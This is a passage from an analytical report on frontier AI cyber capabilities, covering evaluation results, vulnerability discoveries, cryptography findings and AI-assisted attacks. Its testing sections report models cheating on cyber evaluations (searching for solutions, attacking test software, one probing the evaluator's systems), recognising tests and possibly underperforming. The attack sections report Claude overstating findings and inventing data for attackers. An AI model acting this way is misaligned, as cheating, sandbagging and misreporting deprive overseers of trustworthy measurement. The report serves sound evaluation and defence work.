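The overall improvement is clear, but the difficulty labels are less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Nobody knows in advance how hard an undiscovered flaw will be to find, so Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as the system's complexity and how thoroughly researchers have already examined it, and acknowledges that a single estimate can be wrong. The 39% is therefore not a reliable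 measure of the share of truly hard targets that Astra can break into.

The results also can't be compared with those of another model tested some months later. Real products change, and a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier. Irregular's rule is to compare models only when they are tested on the same version at the same time.

On ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 shorter tasks, it had perfect scores in simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, but scored only 52% in evasion (avoiding detection), up from 51% for its predecessor. Most real organisations have at least some security monitoring, so the lack of progress in evasion may matter more than the perfect scores.

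Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while OpenAI reports successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra did find a flaw in a browser during Irregular's tests, but Irregular had first switched off one of the browser's main protections. The two organisations used different targets, and OpenAI's experts may have worked harder to get the best performance from the model. OpenAI's results show that such attacks are possible, but Irregular's suggest that Astra cannot yet carry them out reliably.

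### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, a large American consulting company, published its first Cyber Weapon Index in September 2026 and updated it on 9 September. The company sells cyber security services to the US government, including the armed forces. Evidence that AI attacks are becoming more powerful helps it sell these services, and the word "weapon" helps more than a neutral name would.

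Booz Allen (2026) uses a reasonable method. It gives each model control of a real computer with no special harness, then averages two scores. One measures how well the model finds vulnerabilities in software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets in a complete intrusion, from first access to full control of a test network. The company uses network traffic and security logs to check what each model did, so a false claim of success doesn't raise its score.

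By 28 October the index had grown from 18 models to 30. Claude Opus 5 ranked first and had gained full control of the network in every attempt. American models held nine of the top ten places, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, ranked seventh. It scored 70 for intrusion, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model in the previous index and 86 for the best American one.

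The ranking reflects both how well a model can hack and whether it refuses to. Some models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, refused to attack the network because Booz Allen did not have special permission from their developers. Under the company's formula, a model that scored 80 for finding vulnerabilities but refused every attack would presumably get an overall score of about 40. The ranking is therefore useful for judging what an ordinary customer can do with a model, but misleading about what someone who stole the model could do.

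Although Opus 5 placed first, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed it on almost every cyber test. The results appear in Anthropic's September system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks.

### How to read a success rate

A success rate of 10% sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

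1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%.

The calculation often fails because the attempts are not independent. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts across a test of ten tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, it would solve about nine of them given twenty attempts at each. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, it would still solve only one. Real results tend to fall between these extremes, because attempts by the same model share the same gaps in knowledge.

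A model's average score is more informative alongside the number of tasks it solved at least once. Astra, for example, averaged 59% on Irregular's ten long scenarios. It solved nine at least once and never solved the tenth, so it averaged about 66% on those nine.

Small numbers of attempts leave a lot of uncertainty too. Mythos Preview took over AISI's company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate of about 7% to 65%. For Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, the interval is from less than 1% to about 45%. The ranges overlap so much that the takeovers alone do not show which model is better, though Mythos Preview also did better on average number of steps. Even a model that fails all ten attempts could have a true success rate of up to about 31%.

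In a long attack, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 30% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish more than 70% of the time. This is only a rough estimate because real agents can often retry a failed step, but it helps explain how, within a few months, models went from never finishing the range to usually finishing it.

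### Tests that models outgrow

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the public cyber tests were "totally saturated" and "useless" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells AI-run attack exercises and had trained its own agents to beat those tests, so Slater has an interest in making them look easy. But other evaluators' results largely support his complaint. Epoch AI welcomed ExploitBench as a new test on which top models could still improve, and Astra got a perfect score on it within months.

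A saturated test can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, or show whether a cheaper model has caught up. But it cannot show how far the best models have gone beyond that level, which is usually what a developer needs to know before a release.

### Leaked answers and cheating

Models can learn the answers to a test during training, and some also look for them during the test. NIST reports on its website that CAISI searched its old records and found that models had searched online for published solutions to capture-the-flag tasks.

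AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating more broadly, as breaking the rules of a task or going outside its limits to reach the goal. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some attempts at cyber tasks without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, and did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Some models looked for solutions online, and others attacked the testing software itself. In one test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

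These are rates of attempted cheating, and AISI's automatic monitor probably missed some cases. AISI staff also read the records of attempts before publishing any measure of a model's ability, and AISI says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its results. This review makes its scores more trustworthy than those from evaluators who only count the hidden strings a model retrieves. But it takes time and will become harder if models get better at hiding what they do. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute because models did not reliably admit it.

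### Models that recognise a test

Some agents can work out that they are in a test. AISI put one in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. According to AISI's summary, the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

A model that knows it is being tested might hide its skill, which would make it look less dangerous than it is, or follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use. The second possibility mostly affects tests of behaviour. OpenAI warned in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because the model showed signs of knowing about the testing.

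In tests of hacking skill, deliberate underperformance is a greater concern than cheating, but the evidence that models break rules to pass tests suggests that they are trying to succeed. A future model might still hold back, and a current one may sometimes do so.

### Too little effort, and too little resistance

Even a large token budget may be too small to show a model's full ability. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when AISI stopped it at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. Safeguards can also hide skill, so evaluators often ask developers to remove them. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with some safety filters off and with open internet access to find out what a determined attacker might achieve. These conditions give a better measure of skill, but they also make the test more dangerous and cheating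 easier.

The lack of defenders has the opposite effect. AISI's company network had no security staff watching it and little of the software for detecting intruders that companies use. An agent could set off alarms without consequences. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain. For these reasons, AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

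The result is still a serious warning for organisations whose networks resemble the test, such as small companies that install updates late and have nobody watching for intruders. It is much weaker evidence of risk to a bank with a full-time security team, and Astra's mediocre score for evasion gives some reason to think detection would help. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to intrusions. Irregular is considering challenges in which an agent must reach its goal without triggering alerts.

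## What have frontier models found in real software, and does it help attackers or defenders more?

A major weakness of staged tests is that a model may have learned the answers in training. Discoveries of previously unknown flaws in real software avoid this problem. But most published counts of these flaws come from the companies whose models did the searching, and outside reviewers have checked only some of the counts.

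### Big Sleep

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built an agent called Big Sleep to search for unknown flaws. It had found its first in real software by November 2024. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) describes its best-known discovery, a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite. Google says that only attackers knew about the flaw and that they were likely to use it soon. The company believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped people from exploiting a vulnerability.

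Google's threat analysts supplied intelligence that led Big Sleep to the flaw. Walker doesn't describe that intelligence, so outsiders can't judge how close an attack was. If Google's account is right, a defender who has some idea of what attackers are planning can use an agent to find and fix the flaw first.

In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found twenty previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that some were in FFmpeg, which processes video, and ImageMagick, which processes images. Within a year, companies were counting thousands of such discoveries.

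### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

The ARTEMIS agents instead attacked a working network of about 8,000 machines at a large research university. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* compared them with ten security professionals, who each received $2,000 and could work for up to ten hours. The researchers counted only what ARTEMIS found in its first ten hours.

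Each flaw earned points for its seriousness and for the skill needed to find and exploit it. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one professional. Nine of the eleven flaws it reported were valid. It also came second on seriousness alone and third on skill alone, so its high rank doesn't depend much on how the researchers combined the two scores. The professionals found 49 different flaws between them, and each found at least one that gave an intruder control of a system.

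The study's summary compares a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the cheaper version, which came seventh and was right in only six of its eleven reports. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so at the time an agent of that quality cost only about $1 an hour less than a professional.

The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS could not use properly. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers could not load its page. When the researchers gave the cheaper version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so it seems to have had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them.

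The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions that they would normally have blocked. The trial is therefore good evidence that agents could find flaws in a real network in 2025, but not that they could do so against an active defence. It also involved only one run of each version. The university's staff repaired every flaw before the study came out, so in this case the findings helped only the defenders.

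### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also began a programme to give defenders early access to the model. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

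By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security that is often used to run firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed both.

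These examples suggest that software may still have more flaws than many people assume, even after experts and fuzzers have searched it for decades.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. The update also reports that Mythos Preview had finished both of AISI's cyber ranges, including the industrial one it had failed to finish in April.

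Mythos was much less useful to some projects. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, received five findings from it. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, and it publishes a running count of the results. A model first lists candidate flaws. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce them, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them.

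The latest figures from Anthropic (2026) are for 2 November. By then, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and acknowledged 3,635. Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives the equivalent figures for May. The comparison is only approximate because the earlier count covers Mythos Preview alone, while the later one covers all Claude models.

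| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in five months, but the number waiting for one tripled.

The 94% confirmation rate is based on the judgement of firms that Anthropic engaged, not the maintainers. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers may never fix because they pose little danger. It excludes the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check, which make up 63% of the total.

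Claude also tends to overrate how serious its findings are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude put 91.5% of the flaws rated by both it and the maintainers in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. In May, the outside firms agreed with 62% of Claude's high and critical ratings that they checked.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, and has followed the project since its launch. About five months in, he found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. The ledger also listed 245 findings as withdrawn. Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends and had updated the ledger only twice, which may account for some of the gap. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in June about the lack of detail, and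 his *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* calls the company's "trust us" approach a big problem.

Despite these caveats, the discoveries as a whole are credible. Even if only the 629 patched flaws were real, that would be about ten times as many as all seven finalists found in the AI Cyber Challenge. The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws is also well supported, though the true number is probably considerably lower than Claude's ratings imply.

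### The test on classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this claim, which is hard to check, to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of AI models before release, so he had a reason to choose a dramatic example. No witness at the hearing was in a position to confirm it. The Senate Banking Committee's notice for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses from a trade association and policy institutes, and none from the NSA or Anthropic.

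SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that an unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a milder account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the test together and that Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean the model had exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

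After The Economist also published Warner's words, people on social media began claiming that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the supposed hack was an authorised exercise. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally, and that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions.

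It is therefore reasonable to believe that Mythos quickly found flaws in some classified systems. Nobody has publicly confirmed which systems the testers chose, what access they started with, how much human experts contributed or whether defenders tried to stop them. The phrases "almost all" and "broke into" come from one senator's account of what a general told him.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

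Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. They have not named the algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries.

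The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes this as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent. The US government issued its first notices about the discoveries on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA, in its own notice, called the weaknesses "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The two notices may not conflict, since a threat can be significant without being immediate.

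These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they can't be fixed by correcting code, and everyone who relies on an affected algorithm has to replace it. NIST has already published standards for replacements, called post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, and the companies say the new findings do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have moved that date up to the first half of 2027.

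Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who in July welcomed the timing of AI's progress. Green reasoned that the world was already changing its cryptographic algorithms, so this was the best time to learn which ones are weak. He made an exception in case AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography depends on, but the December findings do not go that far.

Secrecy gives defenders time only while nobody else makes the same discoveries. Two companies made theirs independently within months of each other, which suggests that others could follow. The joint statement notes that labs outside the United States are also doing this research.

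### Was Mythos a break from the trend?

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's skill with vulnerabilities as a leap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, says the model followed the existing trend.

The evidence on finding flaws favours the Forum. A month before the Mythos announcement, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in 2025. Claude had also found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software.

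Other companies have also used AI to find flaws in real software. In January, the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced twelve previously unknown flaws. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* that an AI system built by the security company Aisle found all of them. He later wrote that the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true". In a June letter to the US government, more than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good".

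Anthropic's best evidence comes from Firefox, where Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 using Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't report how much computing time or staff effort each search took, so a larger search may explain part of the increase.

The case for a sudden jump in ability is much stronger for writing exploits. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit, while Mythos Preview often did. Gradual improvement can look sudden on a test like this because an exploit fails unless every part works, but an attacker would still notice the difference.

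This disagreement affects how much defenders gain when a company holds a model back. A true break from the trend would give them a long head start, but if progress is steady, other models soon catch up. Whether or not Mythos Preview was a break in April, the head start lasted months rather than years. GPT-5.5 roughly matched it on AISI's expert tasks within weeks, and by September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench.

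### When the owner of the code repairs it

Defenders have a clear advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it. They also know how the code should behave and have the authority to change it.

Google's Chrome browser shows how well this can work. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two recent versions together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. One bug found early in the year had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. It could have let an attacker who had taken over one part of the browser read files on the user's computer.

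Besides finding vulnerabilities, Google used AI to sort incoming reports, a job that had taken a person five to thirty minutes per report. Models now draft repairs for most of the vulnerabilities, other agents criticise the drafts and write tests, and a developer reviews the result. Popa and Flynn (2025) had already argued, when they introduced Google's code-repair agent CodeMender, that people alone would struggle to keep up with the vulnerabilities AI was finding.

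Google can also catch flaws before they reach users. Its tools check new code every day, and in May they kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the finished browser. Attackers have no equivalent, because these flaws are removed before the software is released.

Similarly, companies using one of Anthropic's Claude products to check their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own code without waiting for volunteers.

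### The backlog as a test

Attackers have a different advantage, because they may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 50 exploitable flaws and its defenders have a 95% chance of finding and repairing each one. On average, two or three flaws would remain, and the chance of removing all 50 would be only about 8%. Attackers still have to find a remaining flaw, and each repair makes that harder. Which side benefits more therefore depends on how quickly repairs reach users compared with how quickly attackers find the remaining flaws.

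Anthropic's open-source figures suggest that repairs are slow. In May the company gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The first of these reasons no longer explains much, because all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, 967 of them (61%) would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the 967 must be false alarms, trivial bugs or flaws that maintainers fixed quietly, but probably not nearly all of them.

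Anthropic also says that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably covers only the bugs that maintainers have already patched, because including those still awaiting a patch would make the average much longer.

Anthropic's capacity to report flaws is also a bottleneck. As of 2 November, about 4,100 more flaws had passed outside review than had been sent to maintainers after that review. Some were duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity. The company says it now plans to shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches deployed.

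A long list of unrepaired flaws does not help attackers unless they obtain it. The flaws existed before Mythos found them, and reporting them privately does not make them more dangerous. The danger is that attackers will find the same flaws with their own models, so the risk depends largely on how often separate searches overlap.

The evidence is mixed on how often separate searches find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had evidently found those independently. Anthropic's cooperating agents and its independent agents had few discoveries in common, though, even when they searched the same projects. If overlap is usually that low, attackers are less likely to find the flaws in the ledger, but defenders' repairs will also remove fewer of the flaws that attackers do find.

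Once a patch is public, attackers can study it, so getting it to users quickly matters more. Google calls the delay before users receive it the patch gap. Chrome's patches appear in its public code first and have typically taken weeks to reach most users. Google is now moving to a new version every two weeks and trying out two security updates a week. Users still have to restart the browser to apply an update, and Google is working on ways to remove that step.

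Few organisations can match that pace, and the average patching delay in health care is more than a year. AI that writes exploits quickly makes such delays more dangerous, even for flaws that defenders found first. More discoveries also mean more patches to test and install, which may lengthen the delays.

More than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in an open letter in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they wrote that organisations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, but the figures on patching support their concern. The letter also claimed that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

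For now, defenders probably have the advantage where they own their code and can update it automatically, while attackers probably have it where software depends on volunteers or users are slow to install updates. Anthropic expects the balance to favour defenders eventually, once developers routinely find flaws before releasing their code. Chrome's example makes that plausible for new software, but the change will take much longer for older software that nobody is paid to maintain.

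### How far established controls go

Many security practitioners think that talk of a new era distracts from measures that already work. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), advisers at a security research firm respond to the test on classified systems by recommending dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest (segmentation), isolating systems that are hard to update, and detecting intruders better.

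This advice makes sense because exploiting a flaw in one program is only one step in an attack, and these controls can stop an intruder at a later step even if nobody has patched the flaw. They also work against people who get in without exploiting software, for example by using a stolen password. AISI's undefended network barely tested such controls, so the models' success there is weak evidence of how they would do against organisations that follow this advice.

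Anthropic largely agrees, and its May update recommends controls that NIST and Britain's NCSC already publish, such as safer default settings, thorough activity logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The company says these controls matter more now because they do not depend on any single patch arriving in time.

But security controls run on software too. OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw, is used to run firewalls, and a firewall that an attacker can crash is less useful for dividing a network. Detection also has to become faster if agents can do in hours what used to take an intruder days. Both problems are reasons to use several layers of controls, not to abandon them.

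The practitioners' argument is most persuasive for organisations that have these measures in place. A hospital that needs more than a year to install a patch may also have old equipment that does not support modern logins and no one to read the logs at night.

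## What part has AI played in real cyberattacks?

Criminals and government spies have used language models at every stage of an intrusion, from researching targets to sorting stolen files. In the best-documented cases since September 2025, agents did most of the hands-on work, but people chose the targets. The intruders relied mainly on stolen passwords, badly configured systems and familiar kinds of flaws. They also seem to have managed without the most powerful models. All the hackers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, used the company's less capable models rather than Mythos or Fable.

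### From writing help to running an attack

Most attackers still use models as assistants. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that malicious users, like other users, most often want help with research and troubleshooting. Some have asked models who reports to whom in a company's finance department, which helps them write emails to deceive a particular employee.

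Earlier editions of the tracker suggest that the move beyond this kind of help was uneven. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse" after finding malware that used AI to change its behaviour during an attack. The tracker's February 2026 edition, covering the last three months of 2025, reported mainly productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and writing malware. By May, Google had seen hackers with suspected links to China running agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security company.

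Anthropic saw a faster change in how people misused Claude. In an operation it discovered in June 2025, people directed the model closely throughout. Three months later, it found a group that left most of the work to Claude and stepped in mainly to approve the next stage.

### The September 2025 espionage campaign

The fullest account of that group is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company detected the operation in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

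The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them. Over ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Several copies of Claude worked at once, exploring networks, looking for vulnerabilities, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. They also kept detailed notes so that a different operator could take over an attack or resume it days later. The group relied mostly on security tools that anyone can download, and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude.

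People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work.

Anthropic inferred this estimate from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and does not explain what it counted as a unit of work. It gives two examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. At the midpoints of those ranges, people accounted for 4 to 5% of the time spent. Their overall share is probably higher because it includes setting up each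 operation.

The share of the work AI did is also a poor measure of how much control it had, because the person who spent ten minutes reviewing an attack could have stopped it.

At its busiest, the operation sent Claude several requests a second, which no human operator could match. That rate is far below the thousands of tests a second DARPA suggested, though one request could set off many tests.

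Claude often overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes made up data. Some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained did not work, and some of the discoveries it reported as important were public information. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's account because the company did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruders. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Kevin Beaumont making this criticism and Daniel Card calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief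 AI scientist, tells a worried US senator that he is being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies.

Anthropic had an interest in making Claude look powerful, and it used the report to recommend AI for defence. But it also admitted that its safeguards had initially failed to stop the campaign and that Claude had invented results, which a company would be unlikely to include in an advertisement.

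Other critics doubted that the models were good enough. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned why attackers should get so much more out of them than everyone else did. Several researchers said that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help. That objection is weaker now, because within a few months Claude Opus 4.6 was completing half the steps in AISI's simulated takeover of a company network. But Opus 4.6 is newer than the models available to the spies, so its results make Anthropic's account more plausible without confirming it.

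In November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security called the campaign "partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), a description that fits the details Anthropic gave well. Logan Graham of Anthropic testified at the resulting hearing, which the committee published as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025).

The complaint about missing evidence still applies to the 2025 report, but Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several later groups, so other companies can look for matches. One of those groups used a theft method that Microsoft had independently described in July.

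### Criminals with a zero-day

On 11 May 2026, Google announced that it had found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop, the first such case it had found. Well-known criminals were working together and planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, but only for someone who already had a valid password. Google told the tool's developers, who issued a patch.

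Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, an unusual number of explanatory notes and an invented severity score for the vulnerability. It had no record of anyone asking a model to write the code, but based on the style it has "high confidence" that a model helped find the vulnerability and exploit it.

The code's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that the model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for help with the exploit. Google also points out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are better at noticing than fuzzers. This makes it more likely that AI found the flaw, though human researchers find such mistakes too.

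The Associated Press reports in *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) that Google would not name the criminals, the tool or the model, but said the model was most likely neither its own Gemini nor Claude Mythos. Google found no evidence of ties to a hostile government. It also said it had disrupted the operation before it did any damage, but in its written report it claimed only that the discovery "may have prevented its use". According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors had probably hindered them.

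Anthropic's September report contains more direct evidence of AI finding zero-days for attackers, because the company could see what its model was doing. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock, even when nobody was at the keyboard. The group confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in one major product on its own test systems. It also found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in one month. The group tried to break into the same kinds of devices at several governments, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the group used the new flaws.

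### Two cases from the Accountability Office

In *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gives two examples of attacks that used AI. In the first, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity, so ordinary precautions would probably have kept the attacker out. AI seems to have helped the attacker reach more targets rather than use more sophisticated methods.

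In June 2026, investigators found that an attacker had built a laboratory for making malware harder to detect. AI agents searched published security research for new techniques, tested malicious code against different security products, and reported the results. GAO lists this as an attack but describes only preparation for one. This use of agents is still worrying because avoiding detection was GPT-6 Astra's weakest area in Irregular's shorter tests.

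GAO took both cases from industry reports and did not investigate them itself. Their appearance in a government document therefore adds little independent confirmation.

### Taiwan and Thailand

On 12 August 2026 Dream, an Israeli security company, described what several experts took to be the first fully autonomous attack on a government. Dream had recovered the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the attackers had built their system on two open-source agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. It ran up to eight agents at a time, in 12 waves over about four days in early July. According to the files, the agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then probed a nuclear safety agency and, as CNN's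 *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports, at least seven energy companies.

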